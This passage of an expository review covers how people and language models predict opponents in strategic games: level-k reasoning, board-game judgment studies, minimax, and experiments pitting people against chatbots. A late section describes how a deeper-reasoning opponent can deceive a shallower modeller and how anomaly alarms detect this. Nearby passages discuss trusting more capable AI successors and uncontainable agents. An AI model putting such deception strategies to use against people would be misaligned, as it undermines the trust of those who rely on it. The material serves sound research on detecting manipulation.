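But the mismatch also followed a pattern, with subjects taking less account of the opponent's incentives when choosing than when predicting. They could say that the opponent would probably go for a large payoff, then choose as if the opponent might do anything. So people can seem more strategic in their stated predictions than they are when they play.

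Weizsäcker's *Ignoring the Rationality of Others* (2003) analyzes experimental matrix games using only the players' choices as evidence. His model has one setting for how strongly a player responds to her own payoffs and another for how strongly she expects her opponent to respond to his. If one of the opponent's two actions pays him $2 more than the other, then in a standard model of this type he chooses it 88% of the time at a setting of 1 per dollar, 73% at 0.5 and 50% at zero. Weizsäcker's estimates implied that players acted as if their opponents were significantly less rational than they were.

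This finding may overstate how poorly people forecast. Some players may choose the secure action because they can't predict their opponent, as many apparently did in Chen and colleagues' ring games. In a model like Weizsäcker's, such a player would appear to doubt the opponent's rationality, even though she had no definite forecast. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results also suggest an overstatement, since people credited opponents with more rationality when asked for predictions than when they played.

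A forecaster loses less money by treating an opponent as noisy than by misjudging how far he looks ahead. If Ben is certain to pass, a forecaster who gives him an even chance of passing still earns $7.50 under the quadratic rule described earlier, while one who is certain he won't pass earns nothing. Most of Hedden and Zhang's subjects began closer to the second mistake, confidently expecting a short-sighted move from an opponent who was looking ahead.

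### Judging 121 unfamiliar board games

The games discussed so far have only a few possible moves. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied larger games that most people had never seen. They designed 121 two-player games in which players place pieces on a grid, as in tic-tac-toe, and usually try to get a certain number in a row. In some versions only diagonal lines count, in others one player starts with two pieces, and in others the first player to complete a line loses.

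Each of 238 people judged ten of these games, as well as tic-tac-toe, without playing an opponent. They read the rules, had at least a minute to think, and could try out moves on an empty board. They then estimated the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player would win if there was no draw. Collins and colleagues combined the two answers into an expected payoff for the first player, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If *d* is the chance of a draw and *w* is the first player's chance of winning otherwise, the payoff is

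(1 − *d*)(2*w* − 1).

Someone who expected 20% of games to be draws and thought the first player would win 75% of the others was predicting a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4.

For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could find or closely estimate the outcome of perfect play. People's average judgments matched it moderately well, with an R² of 0.62, meaning that the two shared 62% of their variation across games. The judgments usually favored the right player. However, the researchers told people to assume that both sides played "reasonably", not perfectly, so a judgment that differs from the optimum may still be a sensible forecast of how ordinary people would play.

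Collins and colleagues explain the judgments with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It simulates a few games, choosing moves for both sides, and counts the results. Each legal move gets points for the line it would build, the opponent's line it would block, and its closeness to the center of the board. Building a line of three is worth 2³ = 8 points. Blocking one is worth 2^2.5, or about 5.7, because the model gives defense slightly less weight unless the opponent is about to win. The model then picks a move at random, with each extra point making a move about 2.7 times as likely.

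The model evaluates the board right after each possible move, without calculating the opponent's reply. Its points for building depend only on the longest line the move would create, so a move that creates two threats at once gets no extra building points for the second. A strong player would look for such a move because the opponent can't block both threats.

Collins and colleagues compared several models with people's judgments of all 121 games:

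| How the model plays its imaginary games | R² with people's judgments |
|---|---|
| Picks any legal move at random | 0.47 |
| Scores moves like the Intuitive Gamer but always picks the highest | 0.53 |
| Uses a large search to play almost perfectly | 0.60 |
| Looks about five moves ahead | 0.65 |
| Intuitive Gamer: looks one step ahead and picks better moves more often | 0.81 |

When Collins and colleagues split the participants into two halves, each half's judgments predicted the other's with an R² of 0.82, so no model could have done much better than the Intuitive Gamer. If people each imagined hundreds of games, they would all give almost the same answer. They actually disagreed about as much as if each had imagined five to seven, a range that includes the six Collins and colleagues used.

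The Intuitive Gamer model's success suggests that people imagine players who look only one step ahead and often miss the best move. This describes beginners well, but not rational optimizers. When 302 other people played 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe for the first time, the model predicted how the games turned out with an R² of 0.72, and people's earlier judgments did about as well. The model also best described how most of the players chose their moves, accounting for more than half of the moves of 243 players. So people who imagined others playing as they would themselves had a fairly accurate idea of how those others played.

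In a separate study of how people predict single moves, Collins and colleagues recruited 314 people to watch recordings of these beginners' games. They stopped each recording near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. Viewers predicted the next move by distributing five clicks over the empty squares. Confident viewers could put all five on one square, and others could spread them out.

Viewers' clicks matched the Intuitive Gamer better than they matched an expert model that looked about five moves ahead or a model that moved at random. Collins and colleagues measured the distance between predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The Intuitive Gamer's distance from the viewers was 0.15 smaller than the expert model's and 0.09 smaller than the random model's. The expert model did worse than the random one partly because it often gave high probability to a few strong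 moves that beginners would find counterintuitive. The Intuitive Gamer did less well on games in which completing a line loses, where its preference for longer lines is a poor guide.

The viewers may not have been predicting the players' moves, because they were asked where the player *should* move next. A viewer could have clicked on the best move she could find while expecting the player to miss it. Still, the viewers gave about as much probability to the moves the players made as the Intuitive Gamer did. Expecting others to play as you would works well among beginners but is risky when the other player is stronger, as when chess experts try to predict a stronger program's moves.

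### Predicting agents that follow a script

People can sometimes predict another player's behavior without putting themselves in that player's position, because some behavior follows a simple rule. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, tested this in a small grid world with walls and colored blocks. They wrote ten programs, such as one that patrols the grid clockwise and another that moves all the pink blocks to a corner, and had ten people act out the same routines in their own way. In one study, 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a person's path and predicted the next five. In a parallel study, people did the same for the programs.

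Jha and colleagues compared these predictions with those of an algorithm called ROTE, which uses a language model to write many short programs that might explain an agent's steps so far. ROTE gives more weight to the programs that fit those steps better, then runs the best ones to predict the next steps. For the scripted agents, ROTE was not significantly less accurate than people at predicting either the next step (*p* = 0.31) or several steps (*p* = 0.17). With so few human predictors, though, a real difference might not have reached significance.

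ROTE also predicted the human players about as accurately as people did overall. It was better at some repetitive patterns, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down, but people were much better at anticipating the clockwise patrol and the player collecting pink blocks. People may have recognized a familiar activity or a goal from the first few steps, which would help less with a rule that had no obvious purpose.

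The agent in this world had no opponent, so viewers didn't have to consider what it expected anyone else to do. They could extend a pattern or infer a goal from 20 steps of evidence. Hedden and Zhang's subjects also saw plenty of their opponent's behavior, but they took most of a session to learn that he was anticipating their own last move.

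## What can be predicted about someone who reasons further than you do?

Hedden and Zhang's subjects could eventually correct their view of the opponent because he looked only a little further ahead than they had assumed, and they could reason that far themselves. Some opponents reason further than a player can follow. The level-k model leaves out this situation because its players never expect an opponent to reason further than they do.

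The reason for this omission is that to predict a player who takes three steps, Ann would have to work through his three steps herself and then take a fourth to find her reply. If she can do that, she is a four-step reasoner, and he doesn't reason further than she does. Agranov and colleagues' fix for the model runs into the same problem. It has a level-2 student expect graduate students to be at level 3, but replying to level 3 takes four steps.

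Ann may believe that Ben is rational without being able to work out what he will do. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) contrasts level-k models with epistemic game theory, which specifies what each player believes about the others' actions and beliefs. In that framework, Ann can assume that Ben's choice is a best response to his expectations without assuming what those expectations are.

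### Two games that separate rational from predictable

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed two games to find out whether people think about opponents this way. In the larger one, Ann picks a row and Ben a column. Each cell gives Ann's payoff and then Ben's, in Canadian dollars:

| Larger game | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
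| *a* | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| *b* | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| *c* | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| *d* | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

A level-1 Ben, who expects Ann to choose at random, picks *C* because it pays him the most on average. Ann's best reply to *C* is *a*, Ben's best reply to *a* is *B*, Ann's to *B* is *b*, and Ben's to *b* is *C* again. Ann therefore expects *B* or *C*, however many steps of reasoning the players take. She can get at least $12 by choosing *a*, and $14 by choosing *b* if she is sure Ben will choose *B*, so the game is worth more than $12 to her.

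If Ann knows only that Ben is rational, she can't rule out any column. His best choice is *A* if he expects *c* and *D* if he expects *d*. Every row has a zero for Ann, so none of her choices is safe.

The smaller game has these payoffs:

| Smaller game | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| *b* | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| *c* | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Here *A* pays Ben more than *B* or *C* whatever Ann does. If Ann knows that Ben is rational, she can predict that he will pick *A* and that she will get $12 by choosing *c*, without knowing anything else about him.

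A player who reasons in levels should therefore value the larger game more. If Ann prefers the smaller one, she must be thinking about Ben in some other way. Halevy and colleagues took this preference as a sign that she can't model him.

Doubt about Ben's rationality doesn't reverse the comparison, at least if an irrational Ben would pick at random. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that he picks at random. If she plays *a* in the larger game, she has a 5% chance of getting nothing. If she plays *c* in the smaller one, she has a 6.7% chance of getting nothing and another 6.7% chance of getting only $8.

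In April 2020, 235 students at the University of Toronto played both games online in Ann's position. Each chose once against an undergraduate and once against a PhD student in economics, both of whom had made their choices earlier. Halevy and colleagues locked the buttons for three minutes so that nobody could rush. For each game, the students then decided between playing the row they had already picked and taking a sure amount between $8 and $14. The amount at which a student switched to the sure payment showed how much she thought the game was worth.

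### What the students preferred

In the full sample in Halevy and colleagues' 2025 version, students valued the smaller game at least as highly as the larger one in 258 of 470 comparisons (54.9%). This would never happen if everyone reasoned in levels. It was hard to detect from the students' choices of row, since 77% of those in the larger game were *a* or *b*, the rows the level-k model predicts.

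The size of the table doesn't explain why some students preferred the smaller game to the larger one. The students also played two other small games in which Ann's payoffs were the same but Ben had no dominant strategy. Those who preferred the smaller game also valued it above both of these, while the other students valued all three small games roughly equally.

In their 2021 draft, Halevy and colleagues reported a similar share, 170 of 322 choices (52.8%), after leaving out students whose answers were inconsistent or hard to interpret. When they dropped every case in which a student valued all three small games equally, 229 of the remaining 338 choices (67.8%) favored the smaller game in the draft, compared with 134 of 263 (51.0%) in the 2025 version. They also interpreted the preference more cautiously in 2025, writing in the abstract that it "could reveal" a belief outside the level-k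 family of models. In the draft, they had treated it as a sign that the player can't predict others.

The caution is justified, because Ann may prefer the smaller game even if she has a definite idea of what Ben will do. Suppose she expects him to choose by average payoffs and sometimes misjudge them. In the larger game, *C* and *A* are close for him ($9.50 and $8.75), so she puts 80% on *C* and 20% on *A*. Her best choice is *c*, worth $10.80 on average. In the smaller game, *A* has a larger lead, so she puts 95% on *A* and 5% on *C*, and *c* is worth $11.40. This is a sensible model of Ben, but level-k models don't allow for it.

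A student who thought like this would value the smaller game at less than $12. In the draft, Halevy and colleagues looked separately at the 177 choices in which a student had picked *c* and valued the game at $12 or $12.25. Those answers suggest the student was nearly certain that Ben was rational. Of these choices, 113 (64%) favored the smaller game, up from 53%. The increase is only weak evidence that trust in Ben's rationality made a difference, because anyone who values the smaller game highly is more likely to rank it first.

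The method may also have missed some slight preferences for the larger game. The sure amounts rose in steps of 25 cents, and in 24 cases the student valued both games at $12.25. If the student preferred the larger game in all 24 cases, the share falls from 64% to 50%.

Even 50% is a lot for a pattern that shouldn't occur at all. Students' notes to themselves support Halevy and colleagues' interpretation. In this group, students who favored the smaller game indicated that the opponent was predictable in 67% of their notes on that game, but in only 34% of their notes on the larger one. For those who favored the larger game, the figures were 41% and 46%.

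It is less clear that the students expected PhD students to out-think them. If they did, they should have favored the smaller game more often against PhD students than against fellow undergraduates. In the 2025 full sample, they favored it in 51% of cases against PhD students and 59% against undergraduates. Two thirds of the students ranked the games the same way against both opponents, while 21% favored the smaller game only against undergraduates and 12% only against PhD students. The result surprised Halevy and colleagues, who had expected students to favor the smaller game more often against PhD students. Many students apparently had trouble following anyone's reasoning in the larger game, whether or not they thought the other person was cleverer.

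### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who can't predict an opponent's moves may still be able to predict how the game will end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued this in two essays. One of them, *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), uses chess as an example. Anyone who could predict exactly where a stronger player would move could make the same moves and play at least as well, so a weaker player can't predict all of a stronger player's moves. Yet Yudkowsky, who plays about two games a year, could confidently predict that he would lose to the former world champion Garry Kasparov.

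Yudkowsky could still predict something about Kasparov's moves. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, giving each a probability of 1/37 is perfectly calibrated, because moves given that probability happen one time in 37, but it is almost useless. He could do better by giving low probabilities to moves that look wasteful or suicidal, though some of these might be brilliant sacrifices.

Suppose a computer picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that Yudkowsky would give to Kasparov's moves in each position. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move would be the same for both opponents, but he would easily beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas Kasparov would probably make such a move because he had seen something Yudkowsky missed.

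In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, and he would predict the same if they had started from another part of the city. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

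The prediction also fails if the friend meets an obstacle they can't overcome, such as a closed bridge on the only road. In chess, the main obstacle is the other player, so Kasparov's skill is a good reason to expect a win against a lesser grandmaster but not against an equal. Yudkowsky would guess the same moves for Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster, and his belief that Kasparov is better would affect only the odds he gave on the result.

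Some readers of the essay thought this was unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole. Another replied that if you know the chances of each bounce, you can work out where the ball will end up without supposing that it has a goal. The random imitation of Kasparov shows that you can't predict the outcome of his games in the same way, from the chances of each move alone.

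One reader's comparison with a thermostat is harder to dismiss. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are there. The reader concluded that Kasparov's case isn't mysterious and that we just don't know how he wins. We can predict that he will beat ordinary masters because his record shows that he can.

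In the 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss a related problem for AI systems that design more capable successors. The designer can't work out in advance everything its successor will do, or it wouldn't need the successor. It therefore has to base its trust on general properties, such as the successor's goals and how it makes decisions.

### A known average from unknown moves

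In small games of pure conflict, a player can calculate the average result and doesn't need to rely on the opponent's record. Suppose Ann picks a row and Ben a column, and the table shows how many dollars he pays her. When the number is negative, she pays him:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

Top is Ann's secure action, since it can't cost her more than $1, while Bottom can cost her $2. But she can guarantee herself more by choosing at random. If she picks Top with probability *p*, her average winnings are

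3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 if Ben picks Left, and

−*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* if he picks Right.

The two are equal when *p* = 3/7, and both are then 1/7. So if Ann picks Top three times in seven, in no predictable order, she wins an average of 1/7 of a dollar (about 14 cents) per round whatever Ben does.

Ben can protect himself in the same way. If he picks Left with probability *q*, Ann averages 4*q* − 1 with Top and 1 − 3*q* with Bottom. These are equal when *q* = 2/7, so if he picks Left 2/7 of the time and Right otherwise, she averages 1/7 whatever she does. The most Ann can guarantee is therefore also the least Ben can hold her to, and this amount is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts are equal in every two-player game of pure conflict with a finite number of choices, a result known as the minimax theorem.

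If Ben plays perfectly, Ann's best forecast of his next move is always Right, which will be correct 5/7 of the time (71%). Even a far better reasoner than Ben couldn't improve on this, because he chooses at random. If Ann instead matched his pattern by guessing Left 2/7 of the time, her accuracy would fall to 59%. She can predict the overall result much better. Over 700 rounds, she can expect to win about $100, give or take about $40.

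Ann's own play ensures that she averages at least 14 cents, and Ben's ensures that she averages no more. If she doesn't know how to play well, she can still predict that she won't average more than 14 cents against a perfect opponent, but she may do much worse. For instance, she may forecast that Ben will play Right and choose Bottom, the best reply. Bottom earns the same 14 cents as Top against Ben's mixture, but if she always plays it, he can switch to Left and win $2 every round.

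Chess is also a game of pure conflict, so the theorem applies to it, but it is far too large for this calculation. Yudkowsky's forecast that he would lose therefore has to rest on what he knows about Kasparov.

### Where forecasts of the result weaken

In a game of pure conflict, if Ann can predict that Ben will do well, she can also predict that she will do badly. When their goals are the same, as in the drive to the airport, she can predict that both will do well. She can infer much less from his skill when their goals only partly overlap.

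Suppose Ann and Ben each write down how much of $10 they want. If the two demands add up to $10 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. The equilibria include Ann asking for $1 and Ben for $9, both asking for $5, and Ann asking for $9 and Ben for $1. As with the two drivers on the empty road, knowing that Ben is rational doesn't let Ann predict which of these will happen. She can't guarantee herself anything either, because he could ask for the whole $10.

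The opponent may also have options the forecaster doesn't know about. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if we can't keep all its possible strategies in mind or say with any precision what it can and can't do. On the chessboard, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, but the novice knows that it won't knock the board over.

Suppose Ben has a third column that Ann doesn't know about, and it costs her $1 whichever row she picks. Her mixture no longer guarantees her 14 cents, and she may lose a dollar every round. But she is still right to predict that she will average no more than 14 cents against a perfect opponent. An extra option can't make Ben worse off if he plays perfectly, since he can ignore it, and in pure conflict whatever helps him hurts her. If their goals partly overlapped, she couldn't be sure of that limit,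 because the unknown option might be better for both of them.

Ann may also be unsure what Ben wants. Suppose he might be a friend who wants her to win as much as possible. As long as she plays her mixture, she averages 14 cents whatever his goal is, because it makes no difference which column he picks. To let a friend help her, she has to give up this guarantee. If she always plays Top, a friendly Ben will pick Left and give her $3, while a hostile one will pick Right and take $1. If *h* is the probability that he is friendly, Top beats the mixture on average when

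3*h* − (1 − *h*) > 1/7, that is, when *h* > 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

Ben is equally good at getting what he wants in both cases, so knowing that he is skilled doesn't help Ann predict whether she will win $3 or lose $1.

Yudkowsky's passenger would face the same problem if the friend driving him to the airport secretly wanted him to stay another night. A friend who knows the city well also knows how to make him miss his flight without being obvious. The passenger can't tell a clever shortcut from a deliberate detour, so he may discover his friend's real goal only after he has missed the flight.

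### Noticing that predictions are failing

A player who can't understand a deeper opponent may still notice that her predictions keep going wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built this ability into simulated players in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. Without it, a simulated player who models others only to a limited depth is easy to manipulate, because a deeper opponent can work out what she will conclude from each of his actions and choose actions that mislead her.

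Alon and colleagues added an alarm that compares the opponent's behavior with what the player's model leads her to expect. When the mismatch is too large, she stops relying on the model and switches to a defensive strategy. She can do this without working out how the opponent is deceiving her.

The game with Left and Right shows how this could work. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben picks his column by tossing a coin. Top would then win her an average of $1 per round, while Bottom would lose her 50 cents, so she plays Top. Ben foresees this and always picks Right. After ten rounds, she has lost $10 when she expected to win about that much. A coin would produce ten Rights in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so she can conclude that Ben isn't tossing one. She can then play Top three times in seven, which protects her against any opponent.

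Ben may be clever enough to anticipate the alarm. Suppose Ann checks after every ten rounds and gives up on her model if he has picked Left fewer than three times. To keep her playing Top, he has to pick Left three times, which costs him $9, while the seven Rights earn him only $7. Ann gains $2, more than the $1.43 her mixture would average over ten rounds. Ben can still win $10 from her before the first check, but he can't gain by deceiving her for long.

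The alarm can also cost Ann money. If Ben really were tossing a coin, he would still set it off on about one check in twenty, and Ann would then give up an average of $1 per round in exchange for 14 cents.

Alon and colleagues tested their method in two games. In one, a sender repeatedly proposes how to divide some money, and if the receiver rejects a proposal, neither gets anything. The receiver has no safe mixture like Ann's, so she has to deter manipulation by threatening to refuse offers at her own expense. The other game is pure conflict with two possible payoff tables. Only one player knows which applies, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves. The method reduced exploitation by players who reason further and made the outcomes more equal.

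Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper player can learn to manipulate the alarm too, though the alarm still limits what he can do. They suggest that people may use a similar alarm, and that an oversensitive one could make them suspect deception where there is none. Hedden and Zhang's subjects seem to have had the opposite problem, since they were slow to give up an assumption that kept failing.

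An alarm also has to respond to the right evidence. Yudkowsky would expect the same moves from Kasparov and from the random imitation, so he would have to tell them apart by whether he was winning, not by how often his opponent made each kind of move.

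## What do people expect of AI opponents, and are they right?

People who play against an AI system usually know much less about it than Chen and colleagues' students knew about their computer opponents. They may know only its name, or only that it is an AI, and have to work out how it will play. Experiments with older computer players give some idea of how people do this.

March's review of 90 experiments with computer players found that people usually act more selfishly and more rationally against computers than against other people. In a public-goods game, each member of a group can keep her money or pay into a fund that benefits everyone but returns less to her than she put in. People contribute about half as much when the other members are computers. In one experimental asset market, mispricing fell by half when each person traded only with computers that she knew would play the equilibrium.

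These changes don't show that people thought the computers were clever. People have less reason to be generous to a computer, and in the asset market they already knew the computers' strategy.

People also often learn to exploit computer players. In repeated games of pure conflict, typically lasting 100 rounds or more, subjects learned to exploit computers that played badly, and even fairly sophisticated learning programs that they knew little about. In one simulated market, however, subjects outperformed many simple learning rules but could not beat a simple program that worked by imitation. In two other simulated markets, sophisticated trading programs did better than people.

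Most of the experimenters explained the computer's strategy in detail, so we can learn little from their results about what people expect when nobody explains it. A 2018 market experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp is an exception. In two of its versions, all the traders were human, but in one of these the traders did not know whether computers were taking part. Price bubbles were smaller in that version, so expecting that computers might be present changed how people traded.

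### Guessing against ChatGPT and Claude

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes studied what people expect of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In April 2024, 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The instructions named the two chatbots and their developers but gave no hint of how the chatbots would play.

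The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots, a drop about as large as the one Agranov and colleagues found when undergraduates faced economics graduate students instead of each other. The number of students who picked 0 rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%). But the students disagreed about what to expect. Half of them guessed lower against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, while about 38% guessed higher, by an average of 7.

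Of the eleven students who picked 0, six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0 or to know similar tasks already. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and share the prize. This is an odd expectation, because the prize is £3 however many players share it, so cooperating can't raise their total earnings. Yet three of these four had passed Barak and Costa-Gomes's tests of high strategic ability, which included solving the two-player version of the game.

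Every student faced the chatbots after finishing the games against people, so some may have picked 0 because they had worked out the game by then. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the one Barak and Costa-Gomes used for the comparison, so they had time to learn beforehand. In those sessions, the average guesses differed by only 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.153), though the share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7% (*p* = 0.066). The students' explanations are therefore better evidence than the averages that some people expect chatbots to reason well.

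### A wrong forecast that cost nothing

Barak and Costa-Gomes put the game to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both now long out of date. Both guessed 50. Claude 2's explanation was that 50 balanced the risk of being too high against the risk of being too low. In its explanation, GPT-3.5 recommended a number near the middle and wrongly called this strategy the "centipede game."

Students who expected the chatbots to pick 0 could hardly have been more wrong, but they won anyway. Let *x* be a student's guess. The average is then (*x* + 100)/3 and the target is (2*x* + 200)/9. A guess below 50 wins if the target is closer to it than to 50, which means that the target must be below the midpoint between them:

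(2*x* + 200)/9 < (*x* + 50)/2, that is, when 5*x* > −50.

Every guess from 0 up to 50 wins. A student who picked 0 missed the target by 22 points, but the chatbots missed it by 28, so she earned the same £3 as a student who had predicted both chatbots' guesses exactly.

The lower number also wins if the two chatbots make any other identical guess above 0. A student who expected them to answer alike could therefore do no better than pick 0, even if she had no idea how well they reasoned. So neither the students' guesses nor their earnings reliably show who forecast well.

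### An auction that separates the label from the opponent

People may play differently against an AI because of how it plays or because of what they have heard about it. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) separates these two causes in an experiment with 1,395 online participants.

Two players competed for a prize of 100 points by raising the highest bid in steps of 5. Each paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize. A player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105, so the bidding can climb past the value of the prize. Each pair played 30 rounds.

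The opponent was a person, a program trained to imitate people, or a program trained to play well against them. Some participants read exactly which kind they faced, others that it was one of two kinds with equal probability, and others only that they had "an opponent." All the descriptions were true, but the same kind of opponent appeared under several of them. For instance, 55 participants who read only "an opponent" and 55 who read "AI trained to play optimally" faced the same program, so a difference between these groups can't come from a difference in the program. Ferraz and Houf combined many such comparisons to estimate the effect of each description with the actual opponent held constant:

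| Opponent that the description named as certain or possible | Change in the median closing price, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7% |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3% (not significant) |
| "An AI" | −3.2% (not significant) |

The bare label "an AI" had no detectable effect, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The two labels that did change the price seem to have affected how often people raised their own bids while ahead. People did this more often when the opponent might be human and less often when it might be an optimizing machine.

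The lower price shows that people respond to the idea of an optimizing machine, but not that they forecast its play correctly. Ferraz and Houf did not ask participants during the auction how they expected the opponent to bid. They asked only afterwards whether the opponent had been a person or an AI, and 61% of those told they would certainly face a person said they had faced an AI. Lower bids also fit opposite forecasts, since a person may bid less because she expects the program to outlast her or because she expects it to give up early.

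The word "optimally" was also a loose description, and a participant who took the program for a rational optimizer would have overestimated it. The program learned from about 104,000 decisions by pairs of people, giving more weight to decisions that turned out well. Over 30 rounds it gained 171 points on average, but its median result was a loss of 85, even though a player can avoid any loss by never bidding.

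The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ferraz and Houf assigned descriptions by session, and the sessions in which people could face the optimizing program came later than the others. Other differences between sessions may therefore account for part of the change in price.

### How language models play guessing games

Later models have played differently from GPT-3.5, which guessed 50. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated 16 earlier guessing experiments with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and described the original players to the models. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models guessed close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and much higher against first-year students. However, they often guessed too low to win because they overestimated how far people would reason.

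Many of the German magazine readers who had solved the game made the same mistake. But the models' analysis of the game was incomplete too, since they failed to find the dominant strategy of picking 0 in the two-player version.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models in October 2025. Each model played the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three kinds of opponents: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you." The table gives the median guesses of six of the models:

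| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 28 models, 21 clearly guessed lower against AI models than against humans, and for 12 of these the median guess against AI models was 0. Kim interprets this pattern as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models treat the description of their opponents as information about how far those opponents will reason. Adding "like you" lowered the median guess of those 21 models by only about one more point on average.

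A guess of about 22 against humans is quite good. It would have been close to the target for Nagel's students, though too low for the Caltech board and too high for game theorists. So the tendency to overestimate people that Alekseenko and colleagues found doesn't show up clearly when opponents are described only as "humans."

The models that guessed 0 against other AI models may not have been the best forecasters. In Kim's data, the 28 models guessed 8.6 on average against AI models, so the target for a group of all 28 would have been about 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median guess of 9 was closer to this than GPT-5's 0. Without the seven models that did not clearly distinguish between opponents, the target would have been about 3.3, and 0 would have been closer than 9.

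### Games that models are less likely to have memorized

Guessing games appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model that picks 0 may be reproducing an answer from its training data. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) therefore altered three known games and invented a fourth in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

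In one of the altered games, two players each ask for 1 to 20 points. If the requests add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80% of her request and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player asks for 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on.

When given a description of the opponent's level, three of the models chose the right reply in 84–88% of trials, even though some took as many as ten steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in only 49%, mainly because it tended to stop one step short when the task took more than four. Most people in the experiments described earlier did not reliably get beyond one or two steps.

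The models seemed to do much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past requests. In this game, Zhang and Sarkar counted the models' answers as correct in fewer than 3% of trials, although in another game the models were still right at least 80% of the time.

However, at least some of the apparent errors behind the low score may have been better replies to the opponent the models had observed than the "correct" ones. Zhang and Sarkar added random variation to the past requests. By their formula, a level-6 opponent asks for 14 only about half the time and usually asks for less otherwise. The "correct" reply of 13 would then earn 5.4 points on average, while asking for 10 would earn 8.1.

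### Should a forecaster assume equilibrium play?

The equilibrium is not a good general forecast of how current language models play. In the guessing game, it is fairly accurate if a recent model believes that its opponents are other AI models, but about 20 points too low if the model believes that they are people.

The forecast also fails when a model can learn to exploit its opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, and compared them with 411 people who had played the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the programs that followed fixed patterns, and found those patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model, did worse than people.

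In equilibrium, a player chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. Wang and colleagues compared this forecast with three methods that learned from a player's past choices, and the equilibrium forecast was the least accurate for all four models and for people. The stronger models had good reason to depart from equilibrium. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play scored an average of two thirds of a point per round. Against a program that followed a rule 90% of the time, a player who discovered the rule could average at least 2.6.

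A better forecast is that a current model will try to reply well to the opponent it believes it faces. The forecaster therefore needs to know how the instructions describe the opponent and which of the opponent's moves the model has been shown. Stronger models released since these tests may find good replies more reliably, but they would not necessarily play closer to the equilibrium, which is often a poor reply to people or simple programs.

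### Cooperation with AI partners in repeated games

Language models don't always choose even a dominant strategy. In comparisons collected by Teo (2026) in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting is dominant, while people cooperated in 37%. If the players expect to meet again, game theory may not give a definite forecast, because both cooperation and constant defection can be equilibria. A player then has to predict which one the other will aim for.

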